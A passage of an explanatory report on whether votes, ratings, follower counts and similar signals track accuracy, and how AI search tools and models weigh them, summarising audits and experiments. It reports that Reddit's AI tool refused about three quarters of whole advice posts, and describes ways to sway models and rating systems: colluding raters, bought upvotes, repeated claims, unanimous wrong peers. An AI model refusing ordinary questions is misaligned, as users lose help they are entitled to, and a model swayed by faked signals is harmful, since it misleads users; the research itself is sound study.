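X's software is designed to remove raters whose ratings often differ from the algorithm's final decisions. Truong and colleagues tested this safeguard on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Once about 12 percent of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the software no longer flagged them as unusual. After that, it published only unhelpful notes.

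Even with honest raters, the algorithm held back more than 40 percent of the helpful notes in every realistic simulation. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 percent of the published ones were unhelpful. X's published notes don't seem to be nearly that bad, since randomly selected users rate them so well. The finding that helpful notes are held back is easier to believe, because it fits the large number of promising notes still waiting for ratings.

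Manipulators can block a note more easily than they can get one published. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0 percent of their targets published. Laprevotte's own rule would reverse this, with 5.6 percent suppressed and 17.7 percent published. A false note is probably worse than a missing one for a model that reads notes, so the present system's weakness is the less harmful of the two.

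The Community Notes algorithm can't correct a mistake that both sides share. Programmers of every political opinion want their error messages to go away, so if the algorithm scored their ratings of the certificate answers, the advice to switch off the check could easily get a high note term. Community Notes works best when the main threat to accuracy is that people support their own side.

### Wikipedia edits that survive

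Another approach bases reputation on what people do with a contribution instead of on opinions or votes. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) raised an editor's reputation when later editors kept their changes and lowered it when someone soon undid those changes. A change counted for more if it survived editing by someone with a high reputation.

To see how this works, compare three versions of a page: the one before an edit, the one just after it, and a later one by somebody else. The researchers' later work uses this measure:

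quality = (distance from *before* to *later* − distance from *after* to *later*) / distance from *before* to *after*

"Distance" is roughly the amount of text you would have to change to turn one version into another. Suppose an editor changes ten words. If a later editor keeps all ten and changes nothing else, the quality is (10 − 0) / 10, or 1. If the later editor restores the old text, it is (0 − 10) / 10, or −1. An edit scores well if it moves the page closer to what later editors want.

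Adler and de Alfaro ran their reputation system on the whole Italian and French Wikipedias, which together then had 691,551 pages and about 5.6 million revisions. Later editors were more likely than average to undo changes by people with low reputations. Human judges, who didn't go by whether a change survived, were also more likely to rate those changes as poor.

This reputation is harder to earn with a joke, because editors usually remove jokes from encyclopedia articles quickly. A voting ring has nothing to vote on, although its members could still leave each other's edits alone. The method fails mainly on pages that few people check. An invented fact about a minor 18th-century poet may survive for years because nobody who knows better reads the page. The method can also fail on disputed subjects, where a determined group may remove a correct edit within minutes because they dislike it.

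How long text survives on Wikipedia also depends on what editors believe, so a common misconception can last as long as a fact. Wikipedia doesn't show scores based on this survival next to its articles, so a retrieval-augmented model would have to calculate them from the page histories, which are public but much longer than the articles.

### Forecasts scored against what happened

A forecasting record doesn't depend on other people's opinions. Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and the site later scores it against the outcome. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

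The measure rewards honesty. Suppose you believe an event has probability *q* but announce *p*. You expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. You therefore can't improve your expected score by sounding more certain than you are. Doing so could still get you more upvotes, since a confident answer may well please more readers than a cautious one.

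A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, just as the meaning of 50 points depends on the forum. Suppose one forecaster answers easy questions, says 95 percent each time and is right 95 percent of the time. Another answers hard questions, says 60 percent each time and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average scores are about 0.05 and 0.24. A fair comparison needs forecasts on the same questions, made at about the same time.

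A short record is also mostly luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 independent events a 70 percent chance each, about 14 should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. Someone who always copies the site's average forecast can build an excellent record without knowing anything about the questions. That record is a good reason to trust their next copied forecast, but the forecast adds nothing to the average, which a model could have looked up directly.

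The greatest limitation is that forecasts can be scored only if there is a clear outcome and somebody records it. Scoring works for elections and inflation figures, although the answer may take years to arrive, but it works much less well for ordinary advice. A programmer who follows advice to switch off a certificate check may never learn whether anyone intercepted the connection, so there is no outcome to score the advice against.

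## Which forum comments do AI search tools pick?

Reddit's AI search tool mostly picks comments already near the top of their threads. In an audit of 30,000 answers, a comment's score was one of the best predictors of whether the tool would use it, while the author's karma made no clear difference. The tool may not use the scores, since voters and software could both be choosing the comments that best answer the question. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT take only a small share of their citations from forums, and that share can change within a week.

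### An audit of Reddit Answers

Reddit launched Reddit Answers in December 2024. The tool searches posts and comments across the site and writes a single answer with quotations and links. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) traced the tool's answers to their source threads.

The researchers started with a year of posts from 20 subreddits where people ask for advice or support, such as r/personalfinance, r/AskDocs and r/relationship_advice. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. The researchers used a language model to turn 500 posts from each subreddit into short questions, because the tool refused about three quarters of the posts when they were submitted whole.

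The researchers asked the tool each of the 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart. They then downloaded every thread the answers cited, a total of 337,690 threads with 14.68 million comments. This let them see both the comments the tool used and the ones it didn't.

When the tool was asked the same question three times, any two runs used exactly the same source posts only 41.8 percent of the time for questions from the large subreddits and 24.6 percent for the small ones. The answers were usually worded almost identically when the sources matched, but almost never when they differed. The random variation therefore comes mainly from the search stage.

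Google's tools have a similar problem. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating a search changed the sources in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, more than it changed the ordinary results.

### Comparing comments in the same thread

Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as selected if the answer quoted it or listed it as a source. Because raw scores from different threads aren't comparable, they converted each score into a percentile within its thread and compared selected comments only with others from the same thread. Anything that all the comments in a thread share, such as the subject or the subreddit, can't explain why the tool chose one over another.

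The results are odds ratios, the numbers by which a difference between comments multiplies the odds of selection. Those odds are the chance that a comment is selected divided by the chance that it isn't. A comment whose percentile was one standard deviation higher had 2.88 times the odds of selection (95 percent interval 2.70 to 3.07). A comment with a 10 percent chance has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.88 gives 0.32, which is a chance of 24 percent. Unlike the likelihood ratios for Stack Overflow's accepted marks, this number doesn't measure how likely a comment is to be true.

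If the percentiles in a thread run evenly from 0 to 100, one standard deviation is about 29 points. Suppose the certificate thread were on Reddit, with the 900-vote comment at the 99th percentile and the 4-vote comment at the 50th. If the two were alike in everything else the analysis covers, the 900-vote comment would have about six times the odds of being selected.

The table gives odds ratios for several differences between comments. The last column covers only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post. Length and time are on a logarithmic scale.

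| Difference between comments | All comments | Top-level only |
|---|---|---|
| Score percentile one standard deviation higher | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| One standard deviation longer | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Contains a link | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| Posted one standard deviation later | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Carries Reddit's "controversial" flag | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| One standard deviation more formal | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| One standard deviation more like a personal account | 0.79 | 0.87 |

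The selected comments had a median percentile of 0.91, against 0.45 for the rest. They were also posted earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, against 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments tend to collect more votes regardless of quality, and they keep some of that advantage in what the tool shows to people who never open the thread.

Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.53 percent of the selected ones. Many of them were probably insults or spam that readers didn't need. But a correction that annoyed the community would also score low, and if the tool left it out, a reader of the answer wouldn't know that anyone had objected.

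### Karma, moderators and paying members

People whose comments were selected had roughly twice as much karma as others in the same threads. But karma had no significant overall association with selection after adjustment for comment length (odds ratio 1.07, 95 percent interval 0.98 to 1.17). Where karma was associated with selection, this was because people with more karma also had more visible comments. A famous user whose comment gets few votes probably has no advantage.

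Moderators' comments had about 22 percent lower odds of being picked than other members' comments. The tools almost never picked comments that a moderator had marked as official, perhaps because many are reminders about the rules.

People who pay for Reddit Premium had even lower odds, at 0.28 times those of other members. Reddit has no obvious reason to penalise its paying customers, so the analysis may be missing some difference in what these people write. Unmeasured differences could also affect the other odds ratios.

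### Formal prose and missing experiences

The tool was more likely to pick comments that sounded like answers. More formal comments had higher odds of selection, and comments with words like "should" and "must" had slightly higher odds. Comments that read like personal accounts, with more first-person pronouns, past tense and words about feelings, had lower odds.

Reddit's voters favor similar comments, but their votes only partly explain the tool's choices. Adjusting for a comment's score, age and position removed about half of the association with formality and just over a third of the association with personal accounts. Two comments with the same score can therefore have different chances of being picked if one is a story and the other is a set of instructions.

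When answers do use personal accounts, they leave out most of the "I" and "my". First-person singular pronouns made up 3.3 percent of the words in the quoted comments and 0.06 percent in the answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, two OpenAI models that answered a sample of the same questions using web search, also used fewer of these pronouns than the comments did, but more than Reddit Answers.

Some of this loss is harmless, because a tool shouldn't write "I" about somebody else's illness. Neither "One user found that the cream cleared her rash" nor "The cream clears rashes" has a first-person pronoun. The first is still a fair report, but the second turns one person's experience into a general claim. Counting pronouns doesn't distinguish them, so the audit doesn't show how often tools make the more serious change.

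### Seven communities in one answer

A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits. The subreddit where a question began supplied only 17.7 percent of the source posts for questions from large subreddits and 15.7 percent for questions from small ones. For questions from small subreddits, about two thirds of the source posts came from larger ones.

Using top comments from different communities can help a user whose question has already come up in one of them. But it mixes comments from communities whose votes aren't equally good evidence.

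The language model that wrote the questions removed most personal details, including nationality and exact location, which probably exaggerated the movement between subreddits. For example, one question from r/PersonalFinanceNZ became "How long are you fixing your mortgage rate right now?", which gave search tools no sign that the person lived in New Zealand.

Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere don't explain the movement. In a sample of 589 questions, they compared the meaning of each question with that of the posts the tool used. For 79.3 percent of the questions, the post the question came from was a closer match than any the tool used. This is a weak test, because each question was a rewrite of its source post and was bound to resemble it.

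### Does a high score cause selection?

Reddit may feed scores into the software that selects comments. The software may instead read only the comments near the top of each thread. Or it may select comments that answer the question, regardless of score or position, and voters tend to like those comments too. Any of these would produce the pattern in the audit. Buying upvotes for an irrelevant comment could work if the software uses scores or position, but would achieve nothing if it uses only relevance.

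The researchers tried to account for relevance by repeating the analysis on only top-level comments, since replies further down often just agree or argue with another commenter. The odds ratio for score fell only from 2.88 to 2.86. However, relevance still varies a great deal among top-level comments, since one can answer the question while the next makes a joke about it.

They also estimated that unmeasured factors would have to be about six times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the association for personal accounts, and 2.7 times as strong for formality. They report no such figure for score. They also did not include a measure of how closely each comment matched the question, although they had used one for posts.

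Another part of the audit has better evidence that votes matter beyond relevance. Every question came from a real post, so that post was always relevant. The tool found the original post for 35.7 percent of questions from large subreddits and 42.6 percent from small ones, and it found high-scoring posts more often. By the published odds ratios, a post with ten times the score had about 64 percent higher odds of being found in large subreddits and 42 percent higher odds in small ones. This still doesn't prove that the tool uses votes, because clearly written posts may be both more popular and easier to find.

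Goyal and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Showing that would take an experiment that changes only a comment's score, which outsiders can't run inside Reddit Answers.

### Supported is not the same as correct

The audit checked 2,000 individual claims against comments from the threads the tool had retrieved, but it didn't measure whether the answers were right. One program flagged 28.8 percent of the claims as unsupported, a language model flagged 11.0 percent, and both flagged 8.7 percent. The true rate is unclear, but some claims apparently have no basis in the comments.

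A claim can be fully supported by the comment it cites and still be false, because the comment may be wrong. Whether it helps to pick high-scoring comments therefore depends on how well Reddit's votes track accuracy. Votes seem to track it slightly for general explanations, but there is no good evidence for medical questions like those from r/AskDocs.

### How much do other tools cite forums?

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 rarely cited Reddit when Goyal and colleagues gave them 1,000 of the same questions. Reddit accounted for 18 of their 4,932 citations, or 0.4 percent. They cited official and medical sites, such as those of the British health service and the US tax authority, much more often. When the models could decide whether to search, GPT-5 did so for 20 percent of the questions and GPT-4o-mini for 3.6 percent.

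Google's tools cite social media and forums more often than GPT-4o-mini with web search does. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems in *Answer Bubbles*. Social media and forums received 0.1 percent of the citations from GPT-4o-mini, 8.5 percent from Google's AI Overviews and 13.4 percent of the links in ordinary Google results. The queries dated from around 2018 and mostly asked for facts, so forums might be cited more for requests for advice or recommendations. Two of the researchers also worked on the Reddit audit, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

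A tool can also cite a page and take little from it. Huang and colleagues broke a sample of AI Overviews into separate claims and estimated how well each cited page supported them. Pages from forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same summary. Citation counts may therefore overstate how much forums contribute to what users read.

The most recent figures for ChatGPT come from Promptwatch, a company that helps brands track how AI tools mention them. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports that Reddit received an average of 3.83 percent of ChatGPT Search's citations from July 18 to August 7, 2026, and 0.52 percent from August 14 to 17. Reddit's citations fell much less in Google's tools, by 11 percent in AI Overviews and 31 percent in AI Mode.

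The cause of the fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations is unknown. On August 8, ChatGPT began to restrict far more of its background searches to a single website, and Reddit's share dropped to between 2 and 3 percent. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that the larger fall came six days later. Promptwatch hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data collection. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, notes that Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks, and found no sign of an instruction telling ChatGPT to avoid Reddit.

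A similar fall happened in September 2025. One analyst thought the likely cause was a change at Google that made it harder for other companies to collect results from far down its rankings, where Reddit threads often appear. If so, a forum's influence on an AI tool can drop sharply without any decision by the forum or the tool's maker.

Averages also hide large differences between questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched ten years of posts in one subreddit and drew six of its eight citations from there. For that question, one community's votes could have mattered a great deal, including votes for advice that had since become outdated.

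### Do users want community sources?

People seem to slightly prefer answers that cite community sources, but not necessarily because those answers are better. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a website where people could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models with web search, and vote for one.

Answers did better if they cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok. Answers that cited Wikipedia did worse, perhaps because its articles are long and often unsuitable for questions about recent events. The effects were small. A one-unit increase in citations of technology sites, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent. The categories are too broad to show whether users like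 forum threads in particular.

The votes are a poor guide to which sources deserve trust. Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims next to them. Users favoured answers with more supporting citations, but favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly. A company that trained a model on such votes could teach it to cite more community pages without making its answers more accurate.

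## How far does a model's judgement move when only the score changes?

A small change in a score can greatly affect what a model chooses. In a mock online shop, adding 0.1 stars to a product's rating raised the chance that an AI agent would pick it from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Follower counts can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model accepts, although some models favour sources with fewer followers.

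The evidence here is indirect. The cleanest way to measure the effect of votes would be a metadata-swap test, in which a model sees the same text twice with only the attached score changed. A limited search found no such test of upvotes, karma or badges on forum posts. The audit of Reddit Answers by Goyal and colleagues is not a substitute, because it compared different comments.

Researchers have varied follower counts, star ratings, citation counts and the number of people who agree, rather than forum scores. These differ from forum scores in important ways. For example, follower counts don't include downvotes. None of the experiments showed a model the same score in two communities, so we don't know whether it would treat 50 points differently on a small beekeeping forum than on a huge gardening forum. The experiments also measured how far a model's choice moved, but not how far it should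 have moved.

### Follower counts and conflicting facts

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables about the same fictional person, company or building. The two tables differed in one value, and the model had to choose between them. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't know the answer from their training. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth was 15 October 1986 in the first table and 14 August 1987 in the second. The study used 7,440 such pairs and attached invented sources to them, such as a civil registry, a newspaper or a social media account.

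A model may favour one date for reasons unrelated to the source, such as which table comes first. The researchers therefore measured how much the answer changed when the sources appeared:

source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, divided by the total it gives to A and B. Suppose a model gives A 55 percent when neither table has a source, and 70 percent when A comes from an account with 50,000 followers and B from one with 20. Its source preference is then 15 points. The team averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

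In the follower test, one account had 1 to 99 followers and the other had 1,000 to 999,999. All 13 models tended to choose the value from the account with more followers. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models weren't simply choosing the bigger number.

A follower count is more like karma than like a post score. Eleven of the 13 models also favoured government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media accounts. If this carries over to real search results, a forum comment with any score starts at a disadvantage against an official page.

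The 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. In a further test, they could also answer that the question was impossible to settle, which was correct. Most models gave that option little probability, and 11 ranked the types of source in the same order as before.

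Earlier work suggested that signals like karma and badges have little effect on a model's judgement. In 2024, Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models relied more on a page's relevance to the question than on signs of credibility. Schuster and colleagues point out that this research examined the content of the evidence rather than its source.

### When more followers don't help

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement about followers. The researchers showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. In one version, the only information about each outlet was its number of followers. Some models favoured the outlet with more followers, and others favoured the one with fewer.

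Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so a different choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Schuster and colleagues compared nearly unknown accounts with much larger ones, while Khan and colleagues used news outlets' real follower counts, many of which must be large. The question was also different. A tabloid can have millions of followers and poor standards, so a model that favours the smaller outlet isn't necessarily wrong.

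Other results are harder to defend. Some models responded differently when an outlet's age was given in years rather than as a founding year, although both carry the same information. A model might likewise respond differently to the same score shown as "900 points" or as "top 1 percent of answers", though this experiment didn't include votes.

The models were more consistent about academic journals. They all favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. Perhaps the web pages they were trained on are more consistently positive about a high h5-index than about a large following.

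### The same claim twice

Repeating a claim can matter more than who made it. In another of Schuster and colleagues' tests, a government agency gave one value and a social media account gave a different one. When the account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured its value, and the source preference shifted by an average of 30 points. The second copy added no evidence, since it came from the same account.

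The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each supplied a copy of the claim. When a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government agency. Both cases had the same number of supporters, but the claim appeared more often in the prompt in the first.

This suggests that three comments repeating an error could influence a model more than one comment with a high score. The test is only a rough guide, because the single table named two supporters, while an upvote count can represent hundreds. Still, repetition is easy to buy, as the $14 promotion on Chinese sites showed.

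Removing exact duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but copies on the real web usually differ in wording. The team also tried extra training on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Combined with an instruction to consider source credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent in one comparison, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept about 73 percent of its original preference for a government source over no source.

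Agreement among peers can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six simulated colleagues and asked again. When the colleagues disagreed, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6 percent of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to 62.9 percent.

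Unanimous correct answers helped less, raising the rate at which models corrected a mistake from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. Part of the gap may exist because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. Calling one colleague a "team leader" or something similar had a smaller effect than unanimity. When colleagues were divided, it raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers from 15.6 to 20.6 percent.

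Individual models vary widely around these averages. When six peers gave wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its correct answers, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4 percent. A thread full of people who agree could therefore strongly sway one model and barely affect another.

### Star ratings in a mock shop

Shopping experiments come closest to changing only a score. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a shop page with eight products and told AI agents to choose one for a typical customer. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and office lamps, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels each time. Because each change was independent of the others and of the product's quality, they could estimate a rating's separate effect.

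Their model of the agents' choices gives each feature a coefficient. If a feature changes by some amount, the odds that the agent picks the product change like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(coefficient × change)

For GPT-4.1, the coefficient for the rating was 8.3, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by e^0.83, or about 2.29. For a product with a 10 percent chance, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.255, which raises the chance to 20.3 percent.

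The table shows how a product's chance changes if it starts at 10 percent. The reviews row follows from the published coefficients in the same way.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

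With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 stars could charge 67 percent more without losing sales. The figure was about a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A difference of 0.1 stars is often due only to chance in a few reviews.

This analysis estimates the effects of ratings and review counts separately, so it doesn't show whether the agents gave a rating more weight when it was based on more reviews.

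The "Overall Pick" badge had a larger effect than the rating change on two of the three models. The shop awards this badge, so it resembles a site's endorsement more than a badge that users earn. The badge still helped products when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of product data. This matters for search tools that pass scores to a model as text, without the surrounding page.

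The agents were also less reliable than you would expect from the averages. In a simpler test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated listing 28.7 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent of the time.

### People and models with the same products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent opened the pages of two similar products in an online shop and put one in the basket. The two products' ratings differed by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale.

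Fourteen of the models were between 34 and 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating. For the 30 people who chose between the same products, the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers didn't swap ratings between products, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rating. The better-rated product may also have had a better description. But people saw the same pairs, so better descriptions can't easily explain why the models responded so much more strongly. The exact ratio between the models' response and people's means little, because the human figure comes from a small group and 50 pairs of products.

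The researchers then tried a wider range of rating gaps and found that larger gaps generally had little extra effect. They conclude that many models respond mainly to which rating is higher rather than to the size of the gap. If the same were true of votes, a lead of 12 to 10 could count almost as much as a lead of 900 to 4. In the mock shop, by contrast, agents missed the better-rated listing less often when the ratings were further apart.

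The same model's results can also change with the set-up. Ratings had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano's choices in this experiment, because it nearly always bought the first product it saw. But when Khan and colleagues asked it to choose between sellers on Amazon, it tended to favour those with high ratings.

### When nothing else separates the options

Cherep and colleagues also added single lines of text to product pages. This is a cleaner test because nothing else on the page changed. One line was "This product is a best seller!" and another gave the number of buyers as more than 50,000. Others mentioned experts, limited supplies or special offers. The table shows how many percentage points a line added, on average across all ten, to a product's chance of winning, next to the effect of a higher rating.

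| Chooser | Higher rating | Added line, ordinary pairs | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | Not tested |

In ordinary pairs, the added lines affected GPT-5 and o3 about as much as they affected people. When the products had equal ratings and prices, the same kind of line shifted the models' choices by about 50 percentage points. Price also had a larger effect when ratings were equal. A lower price made GPT-5 75.5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 24.5 points in ordinary pairs.

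A weak signal can determine a model's judgement when the model has no stronger reason to choose. Forum votes might therefore influence a model most when it knows little about the subject, even though they aren't better evidence in those cases.

Models also rely more on their preference for a shop when product information is missing. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models two products that met the same requirements, one from a shop the model tended to favour and one from a shop it tended to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B chose the favoured shop's product 83.9 percent of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions lowered this rate by 17.7 points. It lowered Qwen3.5 27B's rate by only 2.8 points, so extra facts don't always reduce the preference much.

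### Citation counts and famous names

Academic papers also have reputation scores, such as citation counts. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers. They then swapped details such as authors, institutions, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39.2 percent of the time.

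That figure probably overstates the effect of prestige. Only 40.9 percent of the changes favoured a paper that now looked more prestigious. The models also ran on their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers, so some changes may have been random.

A second version of the test inflated the details of mid-ranking papers and left the others unchanged. The models picked the inflated papers 27.1 percent of the time, compared with the 25.6 percent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. Newer and larger models may be less influenced by prestige, at least when they can read an abstract.

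The paper's citation count seems to have been a minor part of the effect. In a pilot with three small models, the prestige of the journal or conference mattered most, followed by two measures of the authors' citation records. The paper's citation count came fourth, ahead of only the authors' institutions. Of the five, it is the closest to a post score, because it counts reactions to a single piece of work.

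### Asking a model about its preferences

A model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its choices. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured sources with fewer followers on X when Khan and colleagues asked it directly, but it favoured sources with more followers when it chose between stories.

Schuster and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, each pairing one model with one contrast between sources. In 139 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the actual one but was stronger. In 38, the two went in opposite directions. Gemma 3 27B, for example, tended to accept facts from younger people over facts from older people, but chose older people when asked who was more credible.

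A model's stated reasons can also mislead, because it may use upvotes without mentioning them. In the study of academic papers, a strong instruction to judge only the content cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6 to 7.6 percent. The share of recommendations that changed with the swapped details fell much less, from 44.2 to 31.4 percent.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

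Khan and colleagues asked models to choose one of three news articles about each of 3,855 events. Telling the models not to favour any outlet barely changed their choices and sometimes strengthened their existing preferences.

A mild instruction to disregard fame and citation counts may even backfire. When Jinadu and colleagues gave models this instruction, the three most advanced ones changed their recommendations slightly more often after the swap, by 3.9 points on average. The increase was statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them.

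When Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, the models' choices moved by no more than 1.3 points. Giving them more specific guidance, that the less favoured shop was usually cheap, moved their choices by between 7 and 23 points. However, this replaced one assumption with another that could be just as wrong.

Information about the user also had a strong effect. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't much value other customers' opinions, the models gave ratings less weight and prices more. The researchers compare such statements to switches because the stated preference tended to dominate the choice. If a user tells a model to ignore votes, it might therefore do so even on questions where votes are good evidence.

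### The newest models, and where the habit may come from

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models are in the study by Song and colleagues, which tested 12, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Song and colleagues tested source names rather than scores. They kept each search result's title and content and changed only the site it seemed to come from. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 points more often when it carried the name of a favoured shop instead of a disfavoured one. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 38.5 points. For academic papers, it was about 14 points for both models.

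Newer models aren't clearly less susceptible. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models in this study had stronger source preferences than the older ones. Khan and colleagues also found stronger preferences in larger models. In the study of academic papers, however, the most advanced models changed their recommendations least.

Song and colleagues showed how such a habit can start. They trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with made-up shop names, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met a request. One shop's name appeared on the better product 80 percent of the time. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time when both products were equally good. When the name had appeared on the better product only half the time in training, they chose that shop's product about half the time.

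A visible score could become the same kind of shortcut if high scores usually accompanied the better answer during training. This is a guess, because the experiment used shop names, not votes. The results do suggest that balancing the training examples could help. Before this training, the same three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54 to 63 percent of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50 to 52 percent of the time.

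## How much weight should a model give a score?

A model should usually give a score little weight, and even less when it can check the claim itself. The right weight depends on how much more often true claims get high scores than false ones in the same community, after accounting for what the model can already tell from the text. Researchers have measured anything close to this in very few communities, so it is safest to start by assuming a score is hardly evidence at all. Where sellers can profit from buying votes, a high score may be a reason for doubt.

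### Use scores, ignore them or weight them

The case for using scores is that ignoring evidence makes judgements worse. Even a weak signal helps on average if the model weights it correctly, particularly when the model has little other evidence. Voters can also know things that aren't in the text. Someone who tried a command and lost their settings may vote the answer down without explaining why.

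People who would ignore scores can reply that votes measure approval. *The Language of Approval* treats Reddit scores this way, rather than as a guarantee of accuracy or quality. A score may then be as irrelevant as a student's name on a proof. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) writes that a model marking a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should give the same mark whether the student is named Mike or Maria. By the same reasoning, advice about certificates shouldn't become more believable because 900 people upvoted it. Ignoring scores also gives people one less reason to fake them.

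The exam comparison works only if the model can check the answer. It can check a proof by reading it through, but it can't stay in a hotel to find out whether the rooms are noisy. Some of the people who upvoted a complaint about the noise may have stayed there.

Supporters of weighting think that the weight a model gives a score should depend on where the score comes from. The history experts in the study by Xu and colleagues mostly agreed with Reddit's voters, while votes on Java security answers were no better than chance. Moltbook, a forum whose members are AI agents, is an extreme case. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.3 percent of comments there had no upvotes, and that the agent with the most karma, 235,000 points, had made only four posts. A model that gave Moltbook karma the same weight as Reddit karma would probably be treating noise as evidence.

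Weighting scores seems right in principle, but it needs a likelihood ratio for each community and each kind of claim, and hardly any have been measured. Until someone measures a ratio, a model that assumes it is near 1 will often behave the same as a model that ignores scores. The two differ where there is evidence that votes are informative.

### What the score adds to the text

The rule for combining a score with what a model already believes is

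odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that in some community, true claims are 1.5 times as likely as false ones to come with a high score. The score then matters most when the model is unsure. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, a high score raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which justifies raising the probability from 50 to 60 percent but no higher. If the model was already 99 percent sure, the probability rises only to 99.3 percent.

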